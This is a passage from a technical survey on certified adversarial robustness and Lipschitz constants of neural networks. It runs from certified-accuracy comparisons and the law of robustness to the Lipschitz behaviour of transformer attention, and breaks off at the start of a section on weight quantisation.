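*Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) names Lipschitz networks and randomised smoothing as the best current methods for input changes measured by Euclidean distance. Researchers compare them by certified accuracy, the share of test images that a model classifies correctly and certifies to a given radius. The table gives leading results from Hu and colleagues for LipNeXt and from Hedayatnia and colleagues for smoothing.

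| Images | Method | Radius | Accuracy, unchanged images | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | LipNeXt | 0.14 | 92.7% | 81.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | LipNeXt | 0.42 | 92.7% | 55.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | Smoothing | 0.75 | 75.2% | 54.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | Smoothing | 1 | 75.2% | 46.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | LipNeXt | 0.14 | 63.6% | 55.2% |
| ImageNet | LipNeXt | 0.14 | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| ImageNet | LipNeXt | 1 | 41.0% | 22.4% |
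| ImageNet | Smoothing | 1 | 79% | 64% |
| ImageNet | Smoothing | 3 | 68% | 29% |

These radii are small. On CIFAR-10, a radius of 0.14 allows one color value to change by 36 shades, or every value to change at once by about two thirds of a shade.

The loss in ordinary accuracy varies widely. On CIFAR-10, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured 94.9% for an ordinary 18-layer network in *PRBench*, so LipNeXt is only about two points less accurate. Smoothing loses about 20 points, but its certified accuracy at a radius of 0.75 is roughly the same as LipNeXt's at 0.42. On ImageNet, where the best ordinary classifiers exceed 90%, LipNeXt loses more than 30 points even at the small radius. Training it for a radius of 1 lowers its accuracy by another 16 points.

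Smoothing looks much better on ImageNet, but Hedayatnia and colleagues certified only 100 pictures. At that sample size, a measured 64% is compatible with a true figure from about 54% to 73%. *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising* (Lei, Berner and colleagues, 2025) reports certified accuracy on ImageNet 5.3% higher on average than earlier diffusion-based methods, using about an 85th of the computation to run.

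LipNeXt's CIFAR figures depend on extra training images generated by a diffusion model. Without them, its best certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at radius 0.14 was 73.2%. Brau and colleagues cite a finding that each doubling of the training set adds about 5% to certified accuracy on CIFAR-10, so further gains from data alone would require increasingly large amounts of new data.

Errors in the certifying program can also inflate these figures. Stopping power iteration early, for example, makes the estimate of L too small and the radius too large. Brau and colleagues describe a test that exploited flaws in one widely used program. The program certified 98.42% of MNIST test images to a radius of 1.58, although attacks found adversarial examples within that distance.

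### Worst case or share?

Testers can estimate how much of a neighbourhood changes the answer, instead of proving that none of it does. They draw random changes to the input from a chosen distribution, run the model on each changed input and count how often the answer stays correct. This measure is called probabilistic robustness, and *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (2026) credits Webb and colleagues with defining it in 2018. The reliability method of Dong and colleagues uses the same kind of count to estimate how much of each cell the model gets wrong.

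The share and the worst case can differ greatly. Zhang and colleagues trained the same 18-layer network on CIFAR-10 in several ways. Each share in the table is an average over correctly classified images, with every pixel value changed by a uniform random amount up to the stated size. The last column gives accuracy over all test images under a strong combination of attacks.

| Training | Accuracy, unchanged images | Answer kept, changes up to 0.03 | Answer kept, changes up to 0.12 | Accuracy under attack |
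|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.9% | 97.6% | 47.1% | 0% |
| With random noise | 94.2% | 99.1% | 70.5% | 0% |
| Adversarial | 83.8% | 99.6% | 94.9% | 46.3% |

The linear score with 784 weights of 0.1 or −0.1 is an extreme case. If the label changes when the score falls by 0.5, an attacker can change it by shifting every pixel by 0.0064 in whichever direction lowers the score. If each pixel instead shifts up or down by 0.01 at random, the chance that the label changes is less than one in 10^60.

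Researchers disagree about which measure a safety argument needs. Dong and colleagues favor the share. Following Webb's group, they argue that finding one adversarial example in a worst-case check doesn't show how common such examples are, and that every practical application has some acceptable level of risk. The share can also be easier to improve. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) shows that for some classes of problems, a model can be robust to most nearby inputs with no more data than ordinary learning needs and almost no loss of accuracy. Worst-case robustness can require arbitrarily more data.

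*Get Global Guarantees* (2025) objects that no finite number of samples can verify a claim about the share. Testers can indeed only say that the share is probably above some level, but a smoothing certificate has the same limitation, and engineers accept such statements about failure rates.

A more serious problem is that the share depends on which random changes the testers choose. For the ordinary network in the table, Zhang and colleagues found that 76% of uniform changes of size 0.08 left the answer correct, compared with 62% of Gaussian ones. If the real changes come from a camera whose noise the testers have measured, the share is the right target, and worst-case protection may reduce accuracy to prevent failures that almost never happen. But if someone is searching for errors, even a share of 99.99% offers little protection.

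Adversarial training improved both measures, so Zhang and colleagues suggest there may be little practical need for separate methods aimed at the share. But in this experiment, adversarial training lowered ordinary accuracy by 11 points, while training with random noise lowered it by less than one.

### What a certificate leaves out

A certificate guarantees that an answer is stable, but the answer may still be wrong. Certified accuracy counts only correct answers, which is possible because test images come with labels. Inputs in use don't, and Brau and colleagues write that no current approach comes close to certifying correctness. A large radius can also guarantee a mistake. If two pictures 0.3 apart have different right answers, a certified radius of 0.4 around one of them means the model gives both the same answer, so it is wrong about at least one.

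The guarantee also ends at the radius. The radius is only a lower bound on the distance to the nearest input that gets a different answer, so a slightly larger change to the input may or may not alter the answer.

A guarantee under one measure of distance may not cover changes that are small by another. *Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization* (Hong, Kundu and colleagues, 2025) lists what Gaussian smoothing guarantees under several distances. Under the maximum distance, which is the largest change in any one value, the guaranteed radius is the Euclidean radius divided by the square root of the number of values. That square root is 388 for a typical ImageNet picture, so a Euclidean radius of 1 covers a simultaneous change of only 0.0026 in every value. To cover every change of up to 0.03 per value on CIFAR-10, as in the tests by Zhang and colleagues, a certificate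 would need a Euclidean radius of about 1.7.

Even a harmless camera movement can change a picture by more than these distances. In a 28-by-28-pixel picture with a black left half and a white right half, moving the edge by one pixel changes 28 values from 0 to 1. The new picture looks almost the same, but its distance from the original is 5.3.

The margin formula works with any distance for which L has a known bound. Brau and colleagues describe a version for text classifiers that measures distance by the number of insertions, deletions and replacements. Its guarantee covers a few typing errors but not a paraphrase that replaces most of the words.

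## How regular are ordinary trained networks, and does size help?

Developers train most neural networks without limiting the Lipschitz constant, L. Khromov and Singh used two simple bounds on L to measure how regular such networks are. Their lower bound is the largest Jacobian norm at any training example, and their upper bound is the product of the layers' Lipschitz constants. They also recorded the average Jacobian norm over the training examples.

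With these two bounds, Khromov and Singh could compare several kinds of network on data sets from MNIST up to ImageNet. Tighter bounds would have restricted the study to small networks. They ran most experiments four times, each from different random starting weights. When they compared networks of different sizes, they kept the learning rate and batch size the same and usually trained until the weights had almost stopped changing.

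### Training makes networks steeper

In their first experiment, Khromov and Singh trained networks with one hidden layer on MNIST1D and compared the bounds before and after training. MNIST1D has 4,000 training examples in ten classes, and each example is a list of 40 numbers.

| Hidden units | Growth of the lower bound | Growth of the upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 63 times | 66 times |
| 65,536 | 40 times | 10 times |

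In one run with 256 units, the lower bound was 0.37 before training, 1.3 after 1,000 passes through the data, 9.9 after 10,000 and 19.4 after 50,000. After the first 2,500 passes, it grew roughly as the number of passes to the power 0.46, so training twice as long made it about 38% larger.

Part of this growth is a change of scale. Once a network classifies every example correctly, scaling up all its scores still lowers cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers. Doubling the scores doubles L, but it also doubles every margin, so the labels and certified radii stay the same. When Khromov and Singh converted the scores to probabilities, the lower bound became much smaller. But scale can't explain all of the growth, because networks trained on squared error, which has fixed targets, also became much steeper, and their bounds ended up only slightly lower than those of networks trained on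 cross-entropy.

Khromov and Singh also derived a limit on L that grows in proportion to the number of training steps. However, their derivation only limits how much the outputs at any two inputs can differ, and a function with a narrow range of outputs can still be steep. *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (Luo, 2025) develops a more detailed theory of how an upper bound changes during training.

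The training method also affects steepness. Adam, an optimiser that scales each weight's update separately, produced much steeper networks than plain gradient descent. In a 20-layer image classifier, a penalty on large weights reduced the lower bound, as did dropout, which switches off random units during training. But Jordan and Dimakis found that such a penalty increased the exact constant of their small networks, so its effect may depend on the task.

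### Where the true constant lies

The two bounds are fairly close for shallow networks but very far apart for deep ones. Khromov and Singh trained ResNet50, a 50-layer image classifier, on ImageNet. Computing the lower bound on all 1.2 million training images at one stage of training would have taken almost as much computation as the training, so they used a random sample of 200,000. The upper bound was about 10^27 before training began, and the bounds eventually differed by about 40 orders of magnitude.

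The fitted curves imply that over the last 30 of the 90 passes, the upper bound grew about 20-fold while the lower bound grew about 22%. A change in the product bound is therefore poor evidence of a change in the function.

Khromov and Singh argue that the true value is near the lower bound, at least for inputs on or around the data. Their clearest evidence is the small network mentioned earlier, which sorts points in a square into three classes. The network has two hidden layers of 100 units, and they trained it on 15 points from each of three overlapping clusters until it classified all 45 correctly. The lower bound was 135.8 and the upper bound 389.1. The largest Jacobian norm they found at a million points across the square, which has sides of 10, was 144.2, and searching a square twice as wide gave the same value. The lower bound comes close here because the class boundaries, where the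 network is steepest, run near the training points.

Two inputs are a very easy case. A million evenly spaced points in that square are 0.01 apart, but with ten inputs the same spacing would take 10^30 points.

Researchers tried to find steeper places in larger networks by mixing examples. On MNIST1D, they added the test examples and a million weighted averages of pairs of examples, and the largest Jacobian norm stayed much closer to the lower bound than to the upper one. For ImageNet, they used ResNet18, a smaller relative of ResNet50, and averaged pairs of the 1,000 training images with the highest Jacobian norms. The norms at these averages were generally higher than at ordinary images, but by less than a factor of two.

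They also perturbed CIFAR-10 images by up to 0.5 with an adversarial attack and recomputed the lower bound for six networks. The bound changed by at most 6%, and for three of the networks it fell. Such attacks are normally designed to increase the loss rather than find steeper slopes, so this was a weak test of whether steeper places exist nearby.

For ResNet18, the largest norm was also still rising as the sample grew.

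| Training images sampled | Largest Jacobian norm (average over 1,000 random samples) |
|---|---|
| 50,000 | 220.5 |
| 100,000 | 235.0 |
| 200,000 | 249.3 |
| 400,000 | 262.2 |
| All, about 1.2 million | about 279 |

The increase ends at 279 because there were no more images, and a larger collection would probably have given a higher value.

Sampling gives good evidence about ordinary inputs. If we take the largest norm among 200,000 randomly chosen training images, we can be 95% confident that at most about 0.0015% of the training images have a larger one. The very large gap between this lower bound and the product is probably due mostly to the product being a loose upper bound. But none of these searches could rule out a narrow spike, so the lower bound can't replace a proven upper bound in an argument about what attackers could do.

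### Wider networks

To study the effect of size, Khromov and Singh trained convolutional networks of increasing width, meaning more channels in every layer. The table gives the lower bound for one run at each width on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images.

| Width | Parameters | Largest Jacobian norm |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 9,985 | 148 |
| 7 | 19,271 | 634 |
| 10 | 38,870 | 756 |
| 20 | 153,340 | 172 |
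| 30 | 343,410 | 124 |
| 40 | 609,080 | 106 |

As the network gets wider, the constant rises and then falls. It peaks near the width at which the network has as many parameters as there are training images, here between 11 and 12. On CIFAR-100, a similar collection with its classes merged into 20 groups, both bounds and the average norm peaked at about this point. So did the loss on test images, a pattern researchers call double descent.

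The usual explanation is that a very small network can't fit all the examples, so it learns a flatter function that gets some of them wrong. Near the turning point, the network can only just fit them, and its function may have to bend sharply to do so. A much wider network can fit the same examples in many ways, and ordinary training tends to find one of the smoother ones. Khromov and Singh saw the same rise and fall in other networks and data sets, but in one series of fully connected networks, the upper bound began to rise again at the largest widths.

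They also looked for a link between steepness and test loss. The hump in the test loss came mostly from variance, which is how much a network's outputs differ between training runs with different starting weights. They proved an upper bound on this variance that grows with the squares of the Lipschitz constants. The bound followed the shape of the measured variance but was far larger, so it doesn't establish that steepness caused the poor test results.

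Adding layers had the opposite effect to adding width. On MNIST1D, with 64 units per layer, the lower bound for trained networks grew roughly as the square of the number of hidden layers once there were at least two. In untrained networks the bound fell with depth, and Nazarov and colleagues found the same for the exact constant. Measurements before training can therefore also be misleading about the effect of size.

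### Noisy labels

Wrong labels make the training data harder to fit. Suppose the correct label is 1 for positive numbers and −1 for negative ones, but we replace every label with 1 or −1 at random. A network large enough to memorise the random labels has to jump between 1 and −1 wherever neighbouring examples disagree. Under squared error, a network that can't memorise them does best by returning 0 everywhere, which gives it a Lipschitz constant of zero.

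Khromov and Singh therefore expected L to rise with label noise while the network could still fit the labels, and then to fall. They trained convolutional networks with widths from 5 to 40 on CIFAR-10, shuffling between 0% and 100% of the labels in steps of 10%. The lower bound on L rose and then fell. With more noise, the peak moved to wider networks, which fits the explanation, since memorising random labels takes more parameters. The widest networks fitted even random labels more smoothly than narrower ones did.

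### The law of robustness

Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved a lower bound on L that depends on the size of the model. If a model with p parameters fits n noisy examples in d dimensions, then, up to constants and logarithmic factors,

L ≥ √(nd/p)

The theorem uses Euclidean distance, with inputs scaled to a length of about 1 and labels between −1 and 1. It has three main assumptions.

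The labels must contain noise, so that even someone who knew the true rule would have an average squared error σ² greater than zero. Fitting the data means getting the training error below σ² by some amount ε, which is possible only if the model has memorised part of the noise. The full bound also contains a factor ε/σ, which is 1 for a perfect fit to coin-flip labels.

The parameters must not be extremely large, and a small change in them must cause only a small change in the outputs. Ordinary networks of moderate depth satisfy this if their weights are bounded.

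The inputs must satisfy a condition called isoperimetry, or come from a mixture of sources that do. For every function f with Lipschitz constant L and bounded outputs, it requires that

probability that f(x) differs from its average by t or more ≤ 2 · exp(−d · t² / (2c · L²))

where c is a constant that depends on the source. Points spread evenly over a sphere satisfy it, as do suitably scaled Gaussian points. In such high-dimensional spaces, a regular function is almost constant on nearly all inputs. With d = 784, c = 1 and L = 1, the output is 0.2 or more away from its average for at most about one input in three million.

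The proof starts with a single function chosen independently of the data. Suppose each label is 1 or −1 with equal probability. The function's average can't be close to both values, so to fit the data, the function must be far from its average on roughly half of the examples. By isoperimetry, the chance that it is this far from its average at one example is at most about exp(−d/L²), ignoring constants, so the chance that it fits all n examples is at most about exp(−nd/L²).

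Nearby parameter settings of a model with p parameters give nearly the same outputs, so it is enough to consider a finite number of functions, about e^p if we ignore logarithmic factors in the exponent. The chance that at least one of these functions fits the data is then at most about exp(p − nd/L²), which is tiny unless p is at least about nd/L². Solving for L gives the law.

For data of MNIST's size, with n = 60,000 and d = 784, the formula gives these values.

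| Parameters p | √(nd/p) |
|---|---|
| 60,000 | 28 |
| 1 million | 6.9 |
| 10 million | 2.2 |
| 47 million | 1.0 |

With a million parameters, L must be at least about 7. If the output is 1 at a training example and falls at that rate, it reaches zero at a distance of 0.15 from the example. Random points on a high-dimensional sphere are typically about 1.4 apart, so a function could fit labels of 1 and −1 at such points with a slope of about 1.4. The million-parameter model must be about five times as steep because it has too few parameters to represent that function.

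These values are only rough, because the proof contains large constants. With c = 1 and logarithmic factors ignored, the version for a finite set of functions gives L ≥ 0.07 for the million-parameter model. This bound is useless, because any function that returns both 1 and −1 on a sphere of radius 1 has L ≥ 1. The law shows how the minimum changes with n, d and p, but it can't give the minimum for a particular network.

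A further problem is that real images vary in far fewer ways than their number of pixels suggests. Bubeck and Sellke called their comparison with real data "highly speculative". They used an effective dimension between 15 and 150 for MNIST and predicted that a regular model needs one to ten million parameters. In earlier experiments by Aleksander Madry and colleagues, accuracy on MNIST under adversarial attack jumped from about 10% to about 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached about 95% at three million.

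For ImageNet, they assumed an effective dimension of about one hundredth of the number of values in an image, and estimated that a robust network would need 10 to 100 billion parameters. Networks trained to resist attacks at the time had 100 million to a billion, so they suggested that these networks might be too small. But they also cited an estimate that ImageNet has only about 40 dimensions. With that figure, the formula gives about 560 million parameters, which is within the range of those networks. They cautioned that data confined to a small region can behave as if it had more dimensions, so neither figure settles whether the networks were too small.

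### Why size alone is not enough

The law gives a minimum for L but no maximum. A model with fewer than about nd parameters can't fit noisy data with a small L, but a larger model can still have an arbitrarily large L. Adding three hidden units to a large network can create a narrow spike between its training examples without changing its outputs on them.

A regular fit exists once p reaches about nd. Bubeck and Sellke construct one by placing a smooth bump at each training example, with height equal to the example's label. In high dimensions, random examples are far enough apart that the bumps don't overlap, so the function fits every label and has a small Lipschitz constant. It has to store n examples of d numbers each, plus their labels, which takes n(d + 1) parameters. This construction doesn't show that training finds such a function. Bombari and colleagues proved that size is sufficient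 in one simplified model of training and insufficient in another, as von Berg, Fono and colleagues note in *The Price of Robustness* (2026).

Khromov and Singh's measurements agree with the law in direction. Doubling the width from 20 to 40 roughly quadruples the number of parameters, which halves the theoretical minimum, and the measured lower bound fell by 38%. At widths 5 and 7, the law constrains the networks little if they were too small to fit the data. The results for depth are harder to reconcile with the law. Bubeck and Sellke's general bound for a network with D layers is √(nd/(Dp)), which would allow deeper networks to be more regular, but the networks trained on MNIST1D became steeper with each added layer. This doesn't contradict the bound, which only limits how small the Lipschitz constant can be.

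The law of robustness still applies to a large network that is shrunk after training. If only s of its p parameters are nonzero, the bound depends mainly on s and only logarithmically on p. Stopping training early avoids the law, which covers only models that have fitted the noise. How often the law matters in practice therefore depends on how noisy the labels are. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (Wu, Huang and Zhang, 2023) cites a finding that about 3.3% of the data in the most-cited data sets are inaccurate or mislabelled.

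### Other data, weights and losses

Wu and colleagues dropped the assumption of isoperimetry and proved that L is at least of order √(n/p) for any distribution of inputs within a ball of radius 1. This bound is weaker than the original law by a factor of √d. In the example with 60,000 images and a million parameters it gives 0.24, which is too small to show that such a model must be steep. They take the weaker bound as a sign that about n parameters, instead of nd, may be enough for a smooth fit to some data.

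They also proved that L has a minimum of order n^(1/d) for models of any size, where n is the number of examples and d is the dimension of the data. The more examples we put into a ball, the closer together they must be, and a function that fits different noisy labels at nearby inputs must be steep. With 60,000 examples, this minimum is about 1.01 in 784 dimensions but 3 in ten dimensions, ignoring constants. If the data really have few dimensions, adding parameters can't make L arbitrarily small unless the model stops fitting the noise.

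The limit on the size of the weights is harder to remove. A single number with enough digits can encode a choice from a huge set of functions, so with unlimited weights one parameter could be enough to select a regular function that fits the data. Bubeck and Sellke built a three-layer network that works this way and violates the law, although its activation function is very unusual.

Networks with one hidden layer are different. Bubeck, Li and Nagaraj originally made their conjecture about these networks, with m hidden units and weights of any size. They have about md parameters, so the predicted minimum is √(n/m), or about 7.7 for 60,000 examples and 1,000 units. *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* (Shmalo, 2026) proves the conjecture for ReLU networks, up to a logarithmic factor.

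Two units can have huge weights and almost cancel, so we can infer little about the function from large weights. Shmalo's proof uses the function's kinks instead. Each ReLU unit creates a kink along a flat surface, and kinks on different surfaces can't cancel each other except where the surfaces cross. If the slope never exceeds L, it can change by at most 2L at a kink, from L in one direction to L in the other. A limit on L therefore limits the size of every kink, which leaves few enough functions to count. Part of the conjecture is still open for smooth activation functions, which have no kinks.

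Bubeck and Sellke also gave a version of the law for any bounded Lipschitz loss. *Does Order Matter* (More, Das and colleagues, 2026) credits Santanu Das and colleagues with an extension to Bregman losses, which include common classification losses.

Von Berg and colleagues proved a version for classifiers judged only by whether the label is right. They use the average distance from an input to the nearest input that gets a different label, instead of the Lipschitz constant of the scores, because rescaling the scores changes that constant without changing any label. If a classifier fits noisy labels and p is at least n, this average distance is at most of order √(p/(nd)) when d is large. In the example with a million parameters, that is about 0.15, the same distance as before.

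They also measured this distance on MNIST and CIFAR-10 by increasing the size of an attack until the predicted label changed. The networks had up to 2,048 units per layer, and all reached at least 99% accuracy on the training data. The average distance increased with width and then levelled off. An attack can miss a closer input with a different label, so the measured distances may be too large. Even when the average is high, some inputs can lie right next to a boundary.

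Von Berg and colleagues suggest that the distance levels off because even the best possible classifier has boundaries at a finite distance from the data, so moving them further away would reduce accuracy. But their fully connected networks classified only about 50% of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly, far below what is possible, so the limit for those networks could only be the best fully connected network.

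### Performance under attack

A small L alone doesn't show that a model will be accurate on new inputs that an attacker has altered. Bubeck and Sellke called the relation between their law and this accuracy a "fantastic open problem". In 2026, More and colleagues proved one connection. They define the loss under attack as the largest squared error an attacker can cause by moving an input by at most ρ.

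Suppose a model has an average squared error of E on its training examples. Moving an input by ρ changes the output by at most Lρ, so the training loss under attack is at most (√E + Lρ)². On new examples the loss is at least σ², because nobody can predict the noise in advance. The difference between the two is therefore at least

σ² − (√E + Lρ)²

With σ² = 1, E = 0.25, L = 2 and ρ = 0.1, the training loss under attack is at most 0.49, but the loss on new examples is at least 1. A developer who checked only the training examples would greatly overestimate how well this model resists attacks, even though the model is fairly regular. If L is 10 instead, the formula no longer guarantees a difference, because the loss under attack may already be high on the training examples.

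More and colleagues used this difference to derive a minimum for L. When they consider all functions with a given Lipschitz constant together, the minimum is of order n^(1/d), as Wu and colleagues also found. When they consider only functions with a small error, the minimum also depends on ρ and the number of examples. Both results apply to models that have fitted noise, and neither gives an upper limit on the loss an attacker can cause on new inputs.

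## Are transformers regular?

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token by a vector (a list of numbers). It updates the vectors in a series of layers, each with two blocks. The attention block updates each vector using the others, and the feed-forward block, a small ordinary neural network, updates each vector separately. The last token's final vector determines a score for every possible next token.

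The product bound needs a finite Lipschitz constant for every step. The feed-forward blocks have one, but standard attention doesn't.

### Why attention has no finite constant

In the simplest case, each token is a single number. Attention replaces xᵢ by a weighted average of all the tokens:

new xᵢ = P₁x₁ + P₂x₂ + … + Pₙxₙ, where Pⱼ is proportional to exp(xᵢ · xⱼ)

The weights P add up to 1. Full-size attention also multiplies the vectors by learned matrices and computes several such averages in parallel, but its weights still depend on products of inputs.

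Suppose the two tokens are x₁ = 0 and x₂ = s. Both products are zero, so the weights are equal and the new x₁ is s/2. If x₁ increases slightly, its product with x₂ grows at rate s, which shifts weight to the second token. The average multiplies that shift by s again. The slope of the new x₁ with respect to the old one is therefore s²/4 + 1/2.

| Second token s | New x₁ when x₁ = 0 | New x₁ when x₁ = 0.1 | Slope at x₁ = 0 |
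|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.57 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 5 | 7.3 | 25.5 |
| 100 | 50 | 100.0 | 2,500.5 |

The slope exceeds any given number when s is large enough, so no finite L works for all inputs. Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2020) proved this for full-size attention in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention*. When one token's vector is zero, the slope at that token grows with the variance of the other vectors, which has no upper limit.

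The unlimited growth comes from the products before the softmax and the averaging after it, not from the softmax itself, which turns the products into weights. Luo and colleagues and *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz* (2025) both put the softmax's Lipschitz constant at 1/2, although some earlier work had used 1. Attention scores from the language model GPT-2 gave a measured ratio of 0.4999, just below the 1/2 limit.

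Kim and colleagues also designed a form of attention with a finite constant. It bases the weights on the squared distance between vectors, so a distant vector gets almost no weight. If Pⱼ is proportional to exp(−(xᵢ − xⱼ)²) in the two-token example, the slope never exceeds about 1.3 for any s. In small models that predicted text one character at a time, this version reached a test loss of 1.008, compared with 1.017 for standard attention. Dividing each attention block by its proven bound brought the block's constant below 1 and raised the best loss only to 1.029, but the model needed 16 layers to reach that loss, twice as many as the best standard model had.

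### What bounding the inputs restores

If the vectors can't exceed a certain length, standard attention has a finite constant too. Most transformers meet this condition, because a normalisation step rescales every vector to a standard size before attention. Castin, Ablin and Peyré (2023), in *How Smooth Is Attention?*, proved that for n tokens with vectors of length at most R,

L ≤ √3 · ‖V‖ · √(‖A‖² · R⁴ · (4n + 1) + n)

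Here the matrix A determines the products, and the matrix V multiplies the average. If R and both norms are 1, the bound is 39 for 100 tokens and 387 for 10,000. Raising R to 10 makes both figures about 90 times larger.

The bound grows with the square root of the text's length. Suppose every token gives nearly all its attention weight to the same token. Moving that token's vector by a small distance δ then moves all n outputs by about δ, so the Euclidean length of the combined change is about √n · δ. This growth disappears if we instead measure the largest change in any one token's vector, which is only about δ.

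Castin and colleagues computed Jacobian norms for single attention layers in BERT, an early language model, and in an untrained GPT-2, on passages of up to 100 tokens from *Alice in Wonderland* and news stories. The norms grew roughly as n^(1/4), where n is the number of tokens. For vectors constructed to be difficult, the norms grew as √n, so the theorem has the right growth rate for the worst case. In the trained GPT-2, growth on real text could be faster than √n, apparently because longer passages produced larger vectors. These experiments don't show whether the slower growth continues for the far longer texts that current models handle.

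Kim and colleagues point out that a finite constant can still be too large to be useful. Normalisation can also be very steep. It divides a vector by its size, so two tiny vectors pointing in opposite directions end up far apart. Software usually adds a small number to the divisor, which keeps the constant finite but can leave it large.

### Training a transformer under a bound

Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025), in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, removed normalisation and kept the Lipschitz bound finite by limiting the weights throughout training. They capped a rescaled spectral norm of each weight matrix, which equals the ordinary spectral norm when the matrix is square.

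The caps work best with Muon, an optimiser whose updates have a norm of at most the learning rate η. Ordinary weight decay multiplies the weights by 1 − λη at each step, and the update can add at most η to their norm. The two effects balance when the norm is 1/λ, so a decay of λ = 0.1 keeps the norm at or below 10. The more common optimiser AdamW has no such limit on its updates, so weight decay doesn't guarantee a limit on the norm of the weights.

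Two other methods gave lower losses for the same bound. Spectral normalisation divides the whole matrix by its norm, which also shrinks directions that the matrix hardly stretches. The soft cap mainly affects the largest stretch factors. It replaces each factor x with x − αx³, then applies x + αx³ to the result. With α = 0.1, a factor of 2 drops to 1.37, a factor of 1 to 0.97, and a factor of 0.1 hardly changes. The program applies these polynomials to the whole matrix at once and chooses α so that the largest factor can't grow past the cap.

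To bound the whole transformer, Newhouse and colleagues combined bounds for its parts, measuring distance by the largest root-mean-square change in any token's vector.

A standard transformer adds each block's output to its input. Even if a block's constant is 1, the sum can double a difference between inputs, and 24 such additions could multiply it by about 17 million. Newhouse and colleagues used a weighted average instead. If the bound before a block is L and the block's own bound is B, the bound after it is

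L · (23/24 + B/24)

for a model with 24 blocks. If every B is 1, L doesn't grow. If every B is 25, L doubles at each block and reaches the same 17 million.

For a feed-forward block, B is the product of the norms of its two weight matrices. The published formula also divides by 1.1289, the maximum slope of the activation function before rescaling. This seems to apply the same correction twice, because the rescaling already reduces the maximum slope to 1, but the effect on the results is small.

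For an attention block, B depends on the size of the vectors. The block multiplies each vector by three matrices to produce a query, a key and a value. Products of queries and keys determine the weights, and the values go into the average. With the products divided by the vectors' dimension, the constant of this step is at most

the larger of 1 and (size of the values) · (size of the queries or keys, whichever is larger)

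The calculation therefore goes through the network twice, first to bound the size of the vectors at every layer and then to bound the Lipschitz constant.

Newhouse and colleagues trained models with 145 million parameters on internet text. Their baseline came from a competition to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Accuracy is the share of next tokens that the model predicts correctly. Activations are the numbers the network computes as it runs. LipsFormer is an earlier design that limits the weights only at the start of training.

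| Model | Cap on weight norms | Lipschitz bound | Training tokens | Accuracy | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | none | none | 0.7 billion | 39.4% | 148,480 |
| Spectral normalisation | 1 | 10 | 0.7 billion | 21.2% | 14 |
| Soft cap | 8 | 10^110 | 0.7 billion | 36.5% | 292 |
| Spectral normalisation | 16 | 10^264 | 2.8 billion | 39.5% | 160 |
| LipsFormer | none | 10^130 | 0.7 billion | 30.1% | 61 |

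The model with a bound of 10 is much worse than the baseline. Its loss of 5.05 corresponds to choosing evenly among about 156 tokens, compared with 27 for the baseline. Matching the baseline took four times as much training text and a bound of 10^264, which is far too large to guarantee anything about a changed input. The caps did make training stable. The same architecture without caps or normalisation failed to train.

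Weights under spectral normalisation exceeded their cap by around 10%, because the program saved time by estimating each norm with only two rounds of power iteration. A strict guarantee would need accurate norms for the finished weights.

### Irregular models or loose bounds?

A bound of 10^264 is almost certainly far above the true constant. With a cap of 16, each feed-forward block can multiply the bound on the vectors' size by about 10.4, so the twelve feed-forward blocks alone can raise that bound above 10^12. Yet the largest activation in a batch of 393,000 tokens was 160. The attention formula multiplies two of these sizes, so the overestimate enters twice at every later attention block. Newhouse and colleagues conclude that the model operates far from the worst case and that their bounds may be loose.

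However, small activations don't prove that the model is regular, since a steep function can have a narrow range of outputs. One batch of ordinary text may also not include the inputs where the model is steepest. The activations show that one part of the calculation is far too pessimistic for ordinary text, but they don't provide an estimate of the true constant.

The 21.2% accuracy is just as ambiguous, because capping every weight matrix rules out some regular functions along with the irregular ones. For example, a strict cap on the norms would exclude the chain of twenty absolute-value blocks, even though the chain's true constant is 1. The loss of accuracy therefore comes from requiring a small bound that this method can prove, and requiring only regularity may reduce accuracy less.

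Smaller models lost little or no performance when their bounds were tight. On Shakespeare's plays, a three-layer transformer with a bound below 2 predicted 60% of characters correctly. Its loss was 1.29, versus 1.47 for a published baseline twice as deep, although Newhouse and colleagues caution that the baseline may not have been well tuned. They also compared two small image classifiers, with bounds of 15.2 and 7,619, that were both about 45% accurate on CIFAR-10. The one with the lower bound stayed accurate under larger attacks.

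Bounds for different models are hard to compare because they depend on the scale of the scores. In the model with a bound of 10, most of the bound comes from a fixed multiplier of 8 on the final scores.

### Transformers with a constant of 1

Another approach is to change the attention step so that it can't increase the distance between two points. Furuya, Murari and Schönlieb (2026), in *Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers*, do this by making each block a step downhill on a convex function. In one dimension, a convex function is one whose slope g(x) never decreases as x increases, and a downhill step with step size η replaces x by x − η · g(x). If g rises at a rate between 0 and M, the new value changes with x at a rate between 1 − ηM and 1. As long as η is at most 2/M, this rate stays between −1 and 1, so two points never move further apart.

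Suppose we use this method to update a token x, and the rest of the text is the two numbers 0 and s. The rule of Furuya and colleagues allows a step size of up to 2/s², which keeps the slope between 1/2 and 1. When s = 100, standard attention had a slope of 2,500, but this rule limits the step size to 0.0002, so the block can change x by at most 0.02. Attention can therefore do little in a single layer when the vectors are large.

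Many layers can make up for this in principle. Furuya and colleagues proved that, on a bounded region, these transformers can approximate any function with a single numerical output whose Lipschitz constant is at most 1 with respect to the token being updated and finite with respect to the rest of the text. The result holds for any number of tokens. A suitable transformer therefore exists, but training might not find it.

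The limit of 1 applies only when the rest of the text stays fixed. Editing a prompt usually changes that text too, and the constant for such changes is finite but could be large.

### Storing weights in very few bits

Developers often compress a language model by quantisation, which stores each weight in fewer than the usual 16 bits. With 2 bits, each weight in a group can have only one of four values.

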